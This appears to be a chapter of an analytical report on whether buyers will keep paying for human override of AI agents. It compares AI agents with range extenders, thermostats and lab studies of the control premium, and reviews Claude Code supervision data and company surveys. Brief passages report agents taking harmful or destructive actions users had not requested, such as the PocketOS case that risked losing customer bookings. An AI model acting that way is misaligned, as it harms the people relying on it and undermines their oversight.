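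Buyers also want more range when they don't trust public chargers to work. University of Washington researchers gave car shoppers hypothetical choices, and those with a negative view of public charging were much less likely to choose an electric car than those with a moderate view. Offsetting that difference would take a 30 per cent discount, 366 extra miles of range or 30,000 more charging stations nationwide.

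Pickup trucks, often cited as another product that people buy for jobs they seldom do, are weaker evidence. Two-thirds of American pickup owners rarely or never tow anything, according to a Strategic Vision survey quoted in The Truth About Cars' *QOTD*. But 61 per cent of people who drive full-size pickups haul something in the bed at least once a month, The Car Guide reports from the same firm's data. Nearly 40 per cent of truck buyers also drive their truck purely for pleasure every week, the firm's president told Carscoops. A truck comes with its towing capacity whether or not the buyer wants it, so these surveys cannot show what anyone would pay for towing alone. *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?* (Hawkins and Armantalab, 2026) similarly treats car ownership as a bundle that serves several goals at once. The same problem applies to AI products, because a firm that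 buys an agent with a pause button may have wanted it for its price or its coding ability.

### What happens to a backup when the main product improves

Some electric cars carry a petrol generator, called a range extender, that recharges the battery on long journeys. It resembles a human override more closely than a bigger battery does, because it is a separate, older system that takes over when the main one runs out.

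Americans seem keen on electric vehicles with a backup generator. Scout, a Volkswagen subsidiary, has taken more than 150,000 reservations for its first trucks and SUVs, and about 85 per cent are for versions with a generator, according to Levin in *Scout Didn't Expect This*. Scout's chief executive had expected about 60 per cent. The electric-only versions should travel around 350 miles and those with a generator about 500. The reservations show a preference for the generator, but customers have not agreed to pay for it. The reservations are refundable, production is not due to start until late 2027, and Scout had not said which version would cost more.

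In China, where many people already own such cars, demand has weakened. Dealers bought 95,000 of them in May 2026, 24.9 per cent fewer than in May 2025, while sales of purely electric cars rose by 16.6 per cent, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). Gasgoo points to faster charging and cheaper batteries as reasons. The newest systems can charge a car from 10 to 80 per cent in 12 minutes, and a larger battery now costs little more than a small one with a generator.

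That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it came from one company, Li Auto, which had been moving its customers to purely electric models. But Cao (2025) reports in *Improved batteries eat into range-extended segment* that retail sales had been declining for months. J.D. Power also found in 2026 that range had become less important to Chinese buyers because cars now largely met their expectations. An industry planner quoted in Gasgoo's *Range-Extenders* said that owners seldom use the engine and that buyers will no longer pay extra just to ease their worries about range. Others in the same article disagreed, and some expected demand to last longer in countries with few chargers. Chinese drivers probably still want to make long trips, but they have less need of a second power source to do it.

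### From cars to AI agents

If AI follows the same pattern, buyers will insist on human override while agents are new and unreliable, then lose interest as agents learn to handle more edge cases. The override formula supports this prediction, since an override prevents less harm as failures become rarer. Undo windows and on-call experts could cover the rare cases for agents, as fast chargers and rental cars do for drivers. But firms would have to trust these backups, and a single failed undo might lead a firm to go back to paying for a reviewer.

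Demand for override may last longer than demand for range extenders. A driver has a battery gauge and usually knows about a long trip days ahead. Someone who gives work to an agent may not know that it has met an edge case until the damage is done, when it is too late to hire a reviewer. The damage can also be much worse. A driver who runs out of charge may lose an afternoon, while PocketOS could have permanently lost its customers' bookings.

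Cost discourages firms from keeping human override. Unlike a driver, who pays for a battery once, a firm pays to keep an override on standby for as long as it has one. Much of that cost is people's time, which is unlikely to get cheaper nearly as fast as battery packs, whose price fell by more than two-thirds between 2015 and 2024.

It is also unclear whether buyers of AI will overestimate or underestimate their needs. The Geneva team's drivers were too pessimistic about something they did every day, but a firm that has never seen its agent fail badly could easily be too optimistic. A log in which 99.9 per cent of tasks went well might make the firm more confident without showing how much harm the remaining tasks could do.

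Companies' demand for override should also follow expected losses more closely than households' demand does, and depend less on worry. Suppose an agent meets a serious edge case once in 10,000 tasks. A household that gives it ten tasks a week will wait about 19 years for one, on average, while a company that gives it 10,000 tasks a day will see about one a day. The company can measure what these cases cost and have a few people on call for all its agents, much as a delivery firm can keep two long-range vans for a fleet of fifty. But the manager who chooses the system may also want a person in place to avoid blame if something goes wrong. She might then keep an override that costs the company more than it saves. Studies of people buying their own cars offer little evidence on how common that would be.

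## Do people pay to keep control over automated systems?

A manager who keeps an override that costs more than it saves may be protecting herself from blame, or she may like making the decision herself. If many people share that preference, they could keep demanding overrides even after automated systems can handle the edge cases that now justify them. The control premium is how much people will give up to decide for themselves.

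The premium people put on control is hard to see in everyday life, because people who keep control usually have practical reasons too. Someone who books her own flights may enjoy choosing, or she may expect to find a better fare than an agent would. Economists therefore use lab experiments, where they can work out what a decision is worth in money and see whether people pay more than that to make it themselves.

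### How large is the control premium?

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) had students in Zurich play a game in pairs. One player, the principal, starts in charge of a project and can hand control to the other, the agent. Whoever is in charge picks one of two versions of the project, one better for the principal and one better for the agent, and decides how much effort to put in. More effort raises the chance of success but uses up points. The principal names the lowest effort she would accept from the agent, and he takes over if he has privately chosen at least that much.

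Her answer shows how much she values being in charge. In one round, success paid the principal 220 points in her preferred version and 190 in the agent's, and failure paid 100 in either. A 60 per cent chance of success cost the player in charge 36 points, so a principal who ran the project herself at that level earned 136 points on average. She would earn the same if an agent ran his version with a 40 per cent chance of success, because he would bear the cost. If she cared only about average earnings, she would hand over to any agent who offered 40 per cent or more. If she required at least 50 per cent, which would earn her 145 points on average, she would be valuing control at 9 points.

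A principal might also keep control because she dislikes risk or cares what the agent earns. To rule this out, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries, one for keeping control and one for giving it up, and asked her what each was worth without mentioning the game. A principal who placed no value on control itself should have valued both lotteries in a pair equally. On average, principals valued the lottery for giving up control 16.7 per cent more, so they had been giving up that much in the game to keep control. The gap in expected money was smaller, at 7.1 per cent. About 83 per cent of principals placed a positive value on control itself, and 16 per cent a negative one.

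The premium for keeping control roughly doubled when the payoffs doubled. It was also larger when the principal and agent wanted similar things than when their interests clashed. We would expect the opposite if principals kept control only because they distrusted agents. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) suggests that fairness explains part of this difference, since a principal who keeps control when interests clash has to impose a worse result on the agent.

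*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports a quiz experiment in which participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a question correctly. To maximise their expected earnings, given their own beliefs about who would be right, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of choices. They did so in 64.9 per cent, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control.

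But as Korting points out, participants who thought their partner was much more likely to be right bet on the partner about as often as someone who cared only about money would. If people treat AI the same way, they will pay to keep decisions they think they make about as well as the system, and hand over those they think it makes clearly better. The control premium would then shrink as AI improves, provided people notice the improvement.

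A substantial minority of people would rather not choose. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, recruited 1,422 people online and found two lotteries that each person liked about equally. They then asked what each would pay to pick one personally instead of having someone else pick. Choosing could not make participants noticeably better off, yet 53.8 per cent would pay to do it, while 27.1 per cent would pay to have someone else choose and 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way. On average, those who would pay to choose offered 14 per cent of the lottery's expected value, and those who would pay to avoid choosing offered 9 per cent. Over the whole sample, the net premium for choosing was 5.0 per cent.

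Freundt and colleagues found that the average premium people paid to keep control halved when a coin toss would make the choice instead of another person. This suggests that some of the premium comes from not wanting another person to decide, and an AI system may not provoke that feeling as strongly. But a coin is a poor stand-in for an AI agent because it has no skill or goals. The premium was also unrelated to scores on standard questionnaires about desire for control, so people who say in surveys that they want control over AI may not be the ones who would pay for it.

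Even a modest premium for control could change whether a firm keeps an override. In the example of the agent that updates customer accounts, if one action in 5,000 is harmful, reviewing every action loses $1.60 per action. An action is worth about $19 on average, so a premium of 8.4 per cent of that value would make up the loss. This is at the low end of what Owens and colleagues found and well above the average in Freundt and colleagues' experiment. But if the premium applies only to the $0.60 of harm that a review prevents, even 30 per cent would add only 18 cents. The experiments don't show which base a firm would use. Participants also made only a few decisions, and the pleasure of deciding may wear off long before someone has reviewed a thousand account updates.

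### How much control is enough?

People sometimes avoid an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether letting people make limited changes to the algorithm's answers would reduce this aversion.

In one experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

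A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The option to adjust by two percentiles attracted almost as many people as the option to adjust by ten, although a two-percentile change can do little about an average error of 17.5. Participants did not use all the control they had. They seem to have cared much more about having some say in the result than about how much they had.

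At least in this setting, giving people a little control over the model led more of them to use it, and mainly for that reason they made more accurate forecasts and earned more. The override formula leaves out this benefit. An override that corrects few errors can still be worth having if people would otherwise refuse a system that is better than they are. In a third experiment, people who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

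The results give less support to the idea that demand for override will keep people involved in the work. If a token adjustment satisfies buyers, a vendor can provide one cheaply and let the system do nearly everything. Participants paid no fee for the power to adjust, so the experiments show only that it affected which method they chose. Dietvorst and colleagues found in a further study that the effect was not specific to machines, since people also preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them.

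*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) had people share tasks in a game with AI partners, and compared partners whose behaviour people could set with partners whose settings were hidden. After adjusting for differences in performance, the study found that people rated the controllable partners as more predictable, more effective and more enjoyable to work with.

### When the utility controls the air conditioner

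Household electricity is a better test of demand for override, because a company or an algorithm can already adjust devices in millions of homes. Power grids must match supply with demand at every moment, which is harder when more of the supply comes from wind and sun. Under direct load control, a household lets its utility turn down an air conditioner, water heater or car charger when the grid is under strain, usually in return for money.

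Few households sign up. Korting cites a 2016 industry report on 32 such programmes, in which participation ranged from 0.3 to 30.4 per cent and averaged 9.4 per cent. In surveys and focus groups, people often say they dislike being controlled and don't trust energy companies. Korting built a laboratory version of the contract to test whether people would dislike losing control even without a company to distrust.

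In the experiment, 180 Cornell students searched for hidden words in a grid and earned $1 for each word. They had 30 seconds but could buy another 30, which raised the average number of words from 3.6 to 7.3. They were willing to pay an average of $2.66 for the extra time. Korting then offered them a gamble with an 80 per cent chance that they could buy the time for $1.25 and a 20 per cent chance that they could not buy it. Being unable to buy the time is like having a utility switch off the air conditioner on a hot afternoon.

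Students named the highest fixed price they would pay for the extra time to avoid the gamble. Someone who valued the time at $2.66 and cared only about averages would pay up to $1.53, which is 80 per cent of $1.25 plus 20 per cent of $2.66. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would raise that figure somewhat. After allowing for this, the students would still pay a premium of about 17 per cent over the predicted price. Korting's most cautious estimate of the premium was 9 per cent, and it reached 32 per cent when the chance of losing control doubled to 40 per cent. About three-quarters of the students would pay some premium.

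Much of this preference for control seems to come from overestimating the value of having an option. Korting described another gamble in which the bad outcome was a price two cents above the most the student had said she would pay. She would not buy at that price, so she would end up with 30 seconds either way, but 70 per cent of students said they would prefer the high price to having no choice. One explained, "I get the option to upgrade or not, even if I chose not to." The option had no real value because students had only one task left and would learn nothing more before deciding whether to buy.

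People did not value every useless option, though. When students priced similar gambles with money at stake, they soon stopped preferring the high price as it rose further above what they would pay. They overvalued options they could imagine using. Many AI overrides are probably options of this kind, since owners can easily imagine needing to stop their agents.

Korting dropped 137 other participants, under rules set in advance, whose answers were too quick, inattentive or inconsistent, or who placed no value on the extra time. She therefore measured the premium among students who understood a fairly complicated task, and the general public may differ.

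Surveys suggest that households also want an override. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Promoting acceptance of direct load control programs in the United States*, asked 1,482 US residents about two programmes that would control their air conditioning in summer. Half would accept with no conditions. A $30 incentive persuaded more people, and an override option persuaded more still. Older people, Republicans and white respondents were less willing to join, and they chose the override over the money more often. An override may therefore be most useful for persuading people who are reluctant to hand over control.

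In *What Will You Accept?*, Liepold and Madlener (2025) asked 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to choose between hypothetical electricity tariffs. The tariffs differed in what they paid, how often and for how long the utility could intervene, which device it controlled, and what control the household kept. The researchers estimated willingness to accept, the least a person must be paid to put up with something, from these choices. It was negative for control options, so people would take less money from a tariff that included them. Payment still influenced their choices most, followed by the length and frequency of the interventions.

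This does not necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that an override did more than money, because they tested only a single payment of $30, and a larger one might well have done more than the override. Both surveys also have the weakness that respondents could say yes without committing to anything. Half of Xu and colleagues' respondents said they would accept load control unconditionally, about five times the average participation rate in the programmes that Korting cites. Some of the gap may be due to customers who have never heard of their utility's programme or haven't got round to joining.

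### What households do with an override

*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studies 2,133 Ontario households that already had an Ecobee smart thermostat. In August 2019, Ecobee invited a random group of them to turn on a set of features, including one that cools the home at times of day when electricity is cheap and lets it get warmer when prices peak. People can set how aggressive this feature is from 1 (off) to 5, and can change the temperature by hand at any time.

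In homes that used the feature, the target temperature rose by an average of 1.7°F (about 0.9°C) in the peak period and the air conditioner ran 88 per cent less. Averaged over all peak hours, homes were only about 0.2°F further from their occupants' preferred temperature, partly because many were empty during the day. The saving was also small, at 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

People overrode their thermostats on about 5 per cent of summer days. They did so on more than 6 per cent of days when it was hotter than 80°F outside and on 2.8 per cent of days when it stayed below 70°F. Most households (1,649 of 2,133) used an override at least once. Some of these households didn't have the new feature and were overriding their own schedules, so the figures reflect how people use programmed thermostats in general.

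Overrides cancelled the energy saving while they lasted, but they were too rare to matter much overall. Even if each one cancelled a whole day's saving, overriding on 5 per cent of days would cost a household little more than a cent a day. People also seldom reduced the automation permanently. By the following January, 72 per cent of those who had enrolled still had their original setting. Of the 318 who had changed it, 45 per cent had made the feature more aggressive. Only 7 per cent had turned it off after enrolling, though about 100 other households had chosen the lowest setting when they signed up.

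A field experiment in Canada shows how much it matters what happens when people do nothing. For *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) worked with an electric utility that paid households to use less power during three-hour "peak events", three or four times a month. The researchers randomly assigned eligible households to offers of three different programmes. They also gave each participating household its own random schedule of events over 17 months, so they could compare its electricity use with and without an event.

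| Programme | What happened in a peak event | Joined after an invitation | Average cut in electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility control | The utility turned devices down unless the household stopped it | 42% | 26.3% |
| App control | The household could turn the same devices down in an app | 48% | 4.8% |
| Manual | The household had to find its own way to use less | 59% | 5.3% |

The households with app control had the same equipment as those under utility control and only had to press a button, but they saved less than a fifth as much. Larger rewards made no clear difference, even though the top payment doubled from $3 to $6. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was time and effort. The few households that saved a lot through the app opened it on 61 per cent of days to earn a few dollars a month.

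When the utility controlled devices by default, households opted out only 4 per cent of the time, counting each device in each event separately. Nine in ten of those opt-outs were for thermostats. The share of people who joined was only six percentage points lower for utility control than for app control, a difference that could be due to chance.

An AI agent that waits for approval is like the app programme, and one that users can interrupt is like utility control. If buyers of AI are as short of time as these households, they will get much more out of agents they can interrupt than agents that wait for approval. A firm could let its customers override its agents and still automate nearly everything.

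But households were not necessarily happy with the other 96 per cent of the utility's interventions. The same inertia that kept people from pressing a button to save electricity could have kept them from pressing one to stop the utility. Blonz and colleagues argue that inertia does not fully explain the low override rate in Ontario, because most households did override at some point, and more often in hot weather. That seems right for thermostats, which people adjust when they feel too warm, but it is less clear for a water heater that turns off for three hours when nobody wants a shower.

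Neither field experiment included a group without an override, so neither shows how many households would have refused automation they couldn't stop. The best evidence on that question still comes from hypothetical choices. A utility could measure this directly by offering the same programme to two random groups of customers, with an override for only one of them, and comparing how many joined and how much payment they required.

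### Is AI work like heating?

The thermostat results probably apply best to AI agents that do small, repetitive jobs within fixed limits. An agent that files email or reorders office supplies on a $200 budget can make annoying mistakes, but its owner can easily correct them. The budget works much like Ecobee's five-point scale, since the owner sets the agent's limits in advance. She may refuse to use an agent she can't stop, even if she never checks most of what it does.

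A system that people can override can still be fully autonomous. For example, someone at work can use her phone to override a temperature change her thermostat makes at home, but she isn't expected to stand ready to do so. Demand for this kind of override supports only the weak reading of the hypothesis.

Rare overrides are better evidence that automation is working well in heating than in most AI work, because people can feel when the temperature is wrong. In Blonz and colleagues' data, the temperature moved rapidly away from what occupants preferred just before they overrode the thermostat. A wrong figure in a customer's account causes no such discomfort. If an owner overrides an agent that handles accounts 5 per cent of the time, the agent may be doing good work, or she may be missing most of its mistakes. She could tell which only by checking a sample of the work separately.

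A thermostat's override also costs almost nothing to keep available, because the button is already there and the people who would press it live in the house. A firm may need to pay someone to follow what an agent is doing. The households' low use of the app therefore suggests that unpaid attention is unreliable, but it may not apply to employees whose job is to supervise agents. If a missed error could cost $5,000, a firm has much more reason to pay for someone's attention than a household has to earn $3.

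Higher stakes should also raise the control premium, if the laboratory results hold elsewhere. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium grew roughly in proportion to the money involved, as did Korting. But their participants earned an average of only about $80 and $14, respectively. Nobody has shown that a person who gives up 10 per cent of a few dollars to stay in charge would also give up 10 per cent of a $100,000 contract.

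People seem to want more control over some kinds of AI work than others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, asking about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them. Respondents were more willing to automate travel and communication than professional tasks or those involving physical or mental health. In their written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or had the final say. These are again stated preferences, but they suggest that heating is among the tasks people are more willing to automate.

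Respondents who expected an agent to save them money wanted more automation, while those who thought it would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less. Fulfillment hardly matters with a water heater, but it could matter a great deal to designers or teachers, who might want to keep part of their job even when an agent does that part just as well. They would keep it because they value doing the work, and being able to stop the agent wouldn't give them that.

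Every experiment and survey described here dealt with people's choices about their own money, homes or tasks. In a firm, the manager who chooses an agent may also be willing to pay a premium for control, and she could be more generous than a household because the money comes from the company's budget. But if competitors run the same agent without a reviewer and charge less, she may have to stop paying the premium even if she still wants the control.

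## How much control do users and organisations keep over AI agents?

How people supervise coding agents is a better guide to the demand for override at work than how they override thermostats. A coding agent can delete a database, while someone who overrides a thermostat has a few cents and some comfort at stake. The companies that sell coding agents can see much of this supervision in their own records.

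### How people supervise a coding agent

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how people had used its agents over the previous few months. Some of the data came from Claude Code, its coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface, which other firms use to build agents on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. The researchers could not read the records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

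At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

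Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that the same sessions had both fewer approvals and more interruptions. Experienced users still approved some actions by hand in more than half of their sessions, and many of the interruptions could have come from those sessions.

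The most experienced users are also unusual. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. People who disliked giving the agent so much freedom might never have used it that heavily. Heavy users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Most interruptions seem to be about steering the work. In 32 per cent, the user wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code. The formula for the value of an override includes only the harm it prevents, so it leaves out much of the benefit these users got from interrupting.

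Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12 per cent it asked for missing passwords or access, as the PocketOS agent should have done. Anthropic warns, though, that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

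On the public interface, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. On the other hand, Anthropic cannot see whether its customers check an agent's work later. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of tool calls for tasks as simple as editing a line of code to 67 per cent for tasks as hard as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

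Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and a single one could do more damage than all the others. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test work before they use it. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will adopt agents in the same way. Checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance, so trust in agents could grow more slowly there.

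### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic argues for a "deployment overhang", in which agents have less autonomy in practice than they could handle. It cites the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was steady, without jumps at each new model release, which suggests that users were gradually giving existing models more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

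Anthropic also compares its data with estimates from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, far longer than the longest turns in Claude Code. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR later reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

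These comparisons exaggerate the overhang. METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs, and an agent may finish in minutes a task that would take a person five hours. In METR's tests, the agent also has no user to consult, and its actions have no real consequences. Above all, a model fails half of the tasks at its time horizon, and few firms would let an agent with that failure rate handle their customers' data unsupervised.

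A firm that can tolerate failure in only one task in a hundred needs to know the 99 per cent horizon. METR doesn't report one because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, and very short ones, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. As a rough estimate, if an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours would have a 99 per cent horizon of about 23 minutes, and one with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours would have a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than with an algorithm.

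Users who often stop an agent may be responding sensibly to its failure rate, but that reason may not last. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If the 99 per cent horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours in about 22 months.

Part of the gap may come from default settings rather than from anyone's judgement of the risks. Claude Code required approval unless users turned this requirement off, and many people never change their settings. Anthropic changed the default in August 2026.

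### Claude Code stops asking

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so users no longer had to approve each action by default. In auto mode, a classifier (an automated check) reviews each tool call and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team plans.

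Anthropic justified the change by arguing that most people made little use of approval. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed all permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Most of the commands were probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people were careless. But in an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, so people probably gave at least some of those approvals without thinking.

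The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude submitted for approval. They may read plans more carefully than permission prompts, since plans arrive less often and are easier to understand than shell commands. Plans may also need changing more often, because a user can dislike a harmless plan. Either way, users exercised their control over what the agent would do far more than their control over each step. A vendor that wanted to preserve useful human control could drop most permission prompts and keep the plans.

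Many overrides remained after the change:

- Users can switch back to manual approval at any time, and the software does so by itself after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.
- Users' own permission rules still apply, except for rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the classifier.
- The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.
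- A company's administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off for everyone.

People can also review an agent's work after it finishes. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and engineers review the proposed code changes in the morning. If nobody is on call, the deployment is fully autonomous while it runs, but the engineers still decide whether to use the result. They have replaced hundreds of small approvals with a single larger one, which works well if the agent can do little damage before morning.

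For some users, auto mode restricts agents more than their previous setup did. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Since mid-May, auto mode's classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions. Engineers who used to skip every check now have a classifier that can stop their agents, although they are no more involved than before.

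Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more useful if it can run for hours without interruption, so its evidence that auto mode is safer deserves some caution. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic also compares auto mode's classifier with ordinary users who click through prompts, not with a trained reviewer. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

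### What people say they would hand over

Coding records contain little evidence about travel, health or household finances. Wheeler and colleagues, whose survey found more enthusiasm for automating travel than health, asked people how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Of the 2,601 answers, 15 per cent were for the entire task, 16 per cent for none of it and the rest for part of it. The share of answers for the entire task was 25 per cent for communication, such as drafting messages and booking appointments, but only 11 per cent for work and 10 per cent for mental health.

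People can want to keep part of a task without wanting an override. The respondents' written descriptions of how the AI should do the task are more direct evidence of whether they want one. About 48 per cent of the 2,156 usable answers included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, and 66 per cent included a request for help or advice, with some including both. Only 8.8 per cent included an explicit request to review, approve, choose or override. One person wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

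That 8.8 per cent probably understates demand for override, because the question didn't mention control and people may have assumed they would have it. Still, the figure suggests that the power to override is not the first thing most people look for in an agent.

People trusted an AI agent more when a human worked with it, but only about as much as they trusted a human working alone. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI together. After the researchers accounted for other factors such as trust, people who wanted more automation were no less likely to think the task needed collaboration.

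The respondents knew more about AI than most people do, and more than half used a language model at least once a day. They were also judging imaginary agents. Using a real one might make them more cautious if it booked the wrong flight, or more relaxed if it booked many flights correctly.

Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yijia Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. If those preferences determined how firms used AI, people would stay involved in a lot of work that agents could do alone. But firms make most of those decisions, and the workers who want to stay involved may not be the ones who pay for that involvement.

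### What companies say

Surveys of companies seem to disagree about how much control they keep. Part of the reason is that they ask different people different questions:

- VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed its own readers and panel members, as Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports.
- Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring networks, is behind the survey in Pogorelec (2026), *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*.
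- Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed technology workers. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, gives the results.
- Vanson Bourne, a market research firm, ran the largest survey, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. The chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy, commented on the findings.
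- KPMG, which advises companies on AI, surveys large US firms every quarter. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports a striking result for technology companies.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were describing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, August | About 118 of the 140 respondents, those whose organisations use autonomous agents | Their firm lets automated tests alone approve some changes to live systems, or is building towards this within a year | 56%, down from 75% in July |
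| Riverbed | Business and IT leaders and technical specialists | Their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval | 77% |
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and other technologists in 177 countries | They rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention | 63% |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Their team's AI can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
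| KPMG, technology firms | Technology-sector leaders | Their firm has identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide alone | 67%, up from 22% a quarter earlier |

Most of these answers are compatible. A firm could hesitate to let AI act alone, as in Riverbed's survey, and still let it make a few low-risk changes, which is enough to count towards VentureBeat's 56 per cent. Vanson Bourne's question covered chatbots, prediction software and older kinds of process automation as well as agents, and a chatbot that answers customers without review is much less alarming than an agent that can change a live database. A developer who tells Stack Overflow that agents never finish a task without human intervention may mean only that she looks at the code before using it.

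The fall from 75 to 56 per cent in VentureBeat's surveys is weak evidence of a sudden loss of trust, because the surveys reached separate, self-selected groups only a month apart. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, although the share also fell among them, from 88 to 61 per cent. Over the same month, reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent. Companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

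Firms have good reasons to become more cautious, however. Plumb reports that 61 per cent of respondents whose organisations test AI before release had, in the previous year, seen an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that affected customers. Among respondents at firms with autonomous agents, the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

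The rise from 22 to 67 per cent that KPMG reports applies only to the technology sector. Across industries, KPMG found that 49 per cent of organisations had defined high-risk uses where AI may not decide alone. The technology figure comes from a second-quarter survey of only 100 technology leaders, all from US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion (KPMG, 2026). A 45-point rise between samples of about that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it would be surprising if nearly half of all large technology firms had written such a policy within three months. Some may already have had similar rules and only later begun to describe them this way.

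KPMG's measures of caution also jumped in the third quarter of 2025, when the share of leaders who were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight rose from 45 to 61 per cent (KPMG, 2025). Firms still gave agents more to do. The share that coordinate several agents across their work doubled from 9 to 18 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (KPMG, 2026) and reached 25 per cent in the third (Blake, 2026, *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*).

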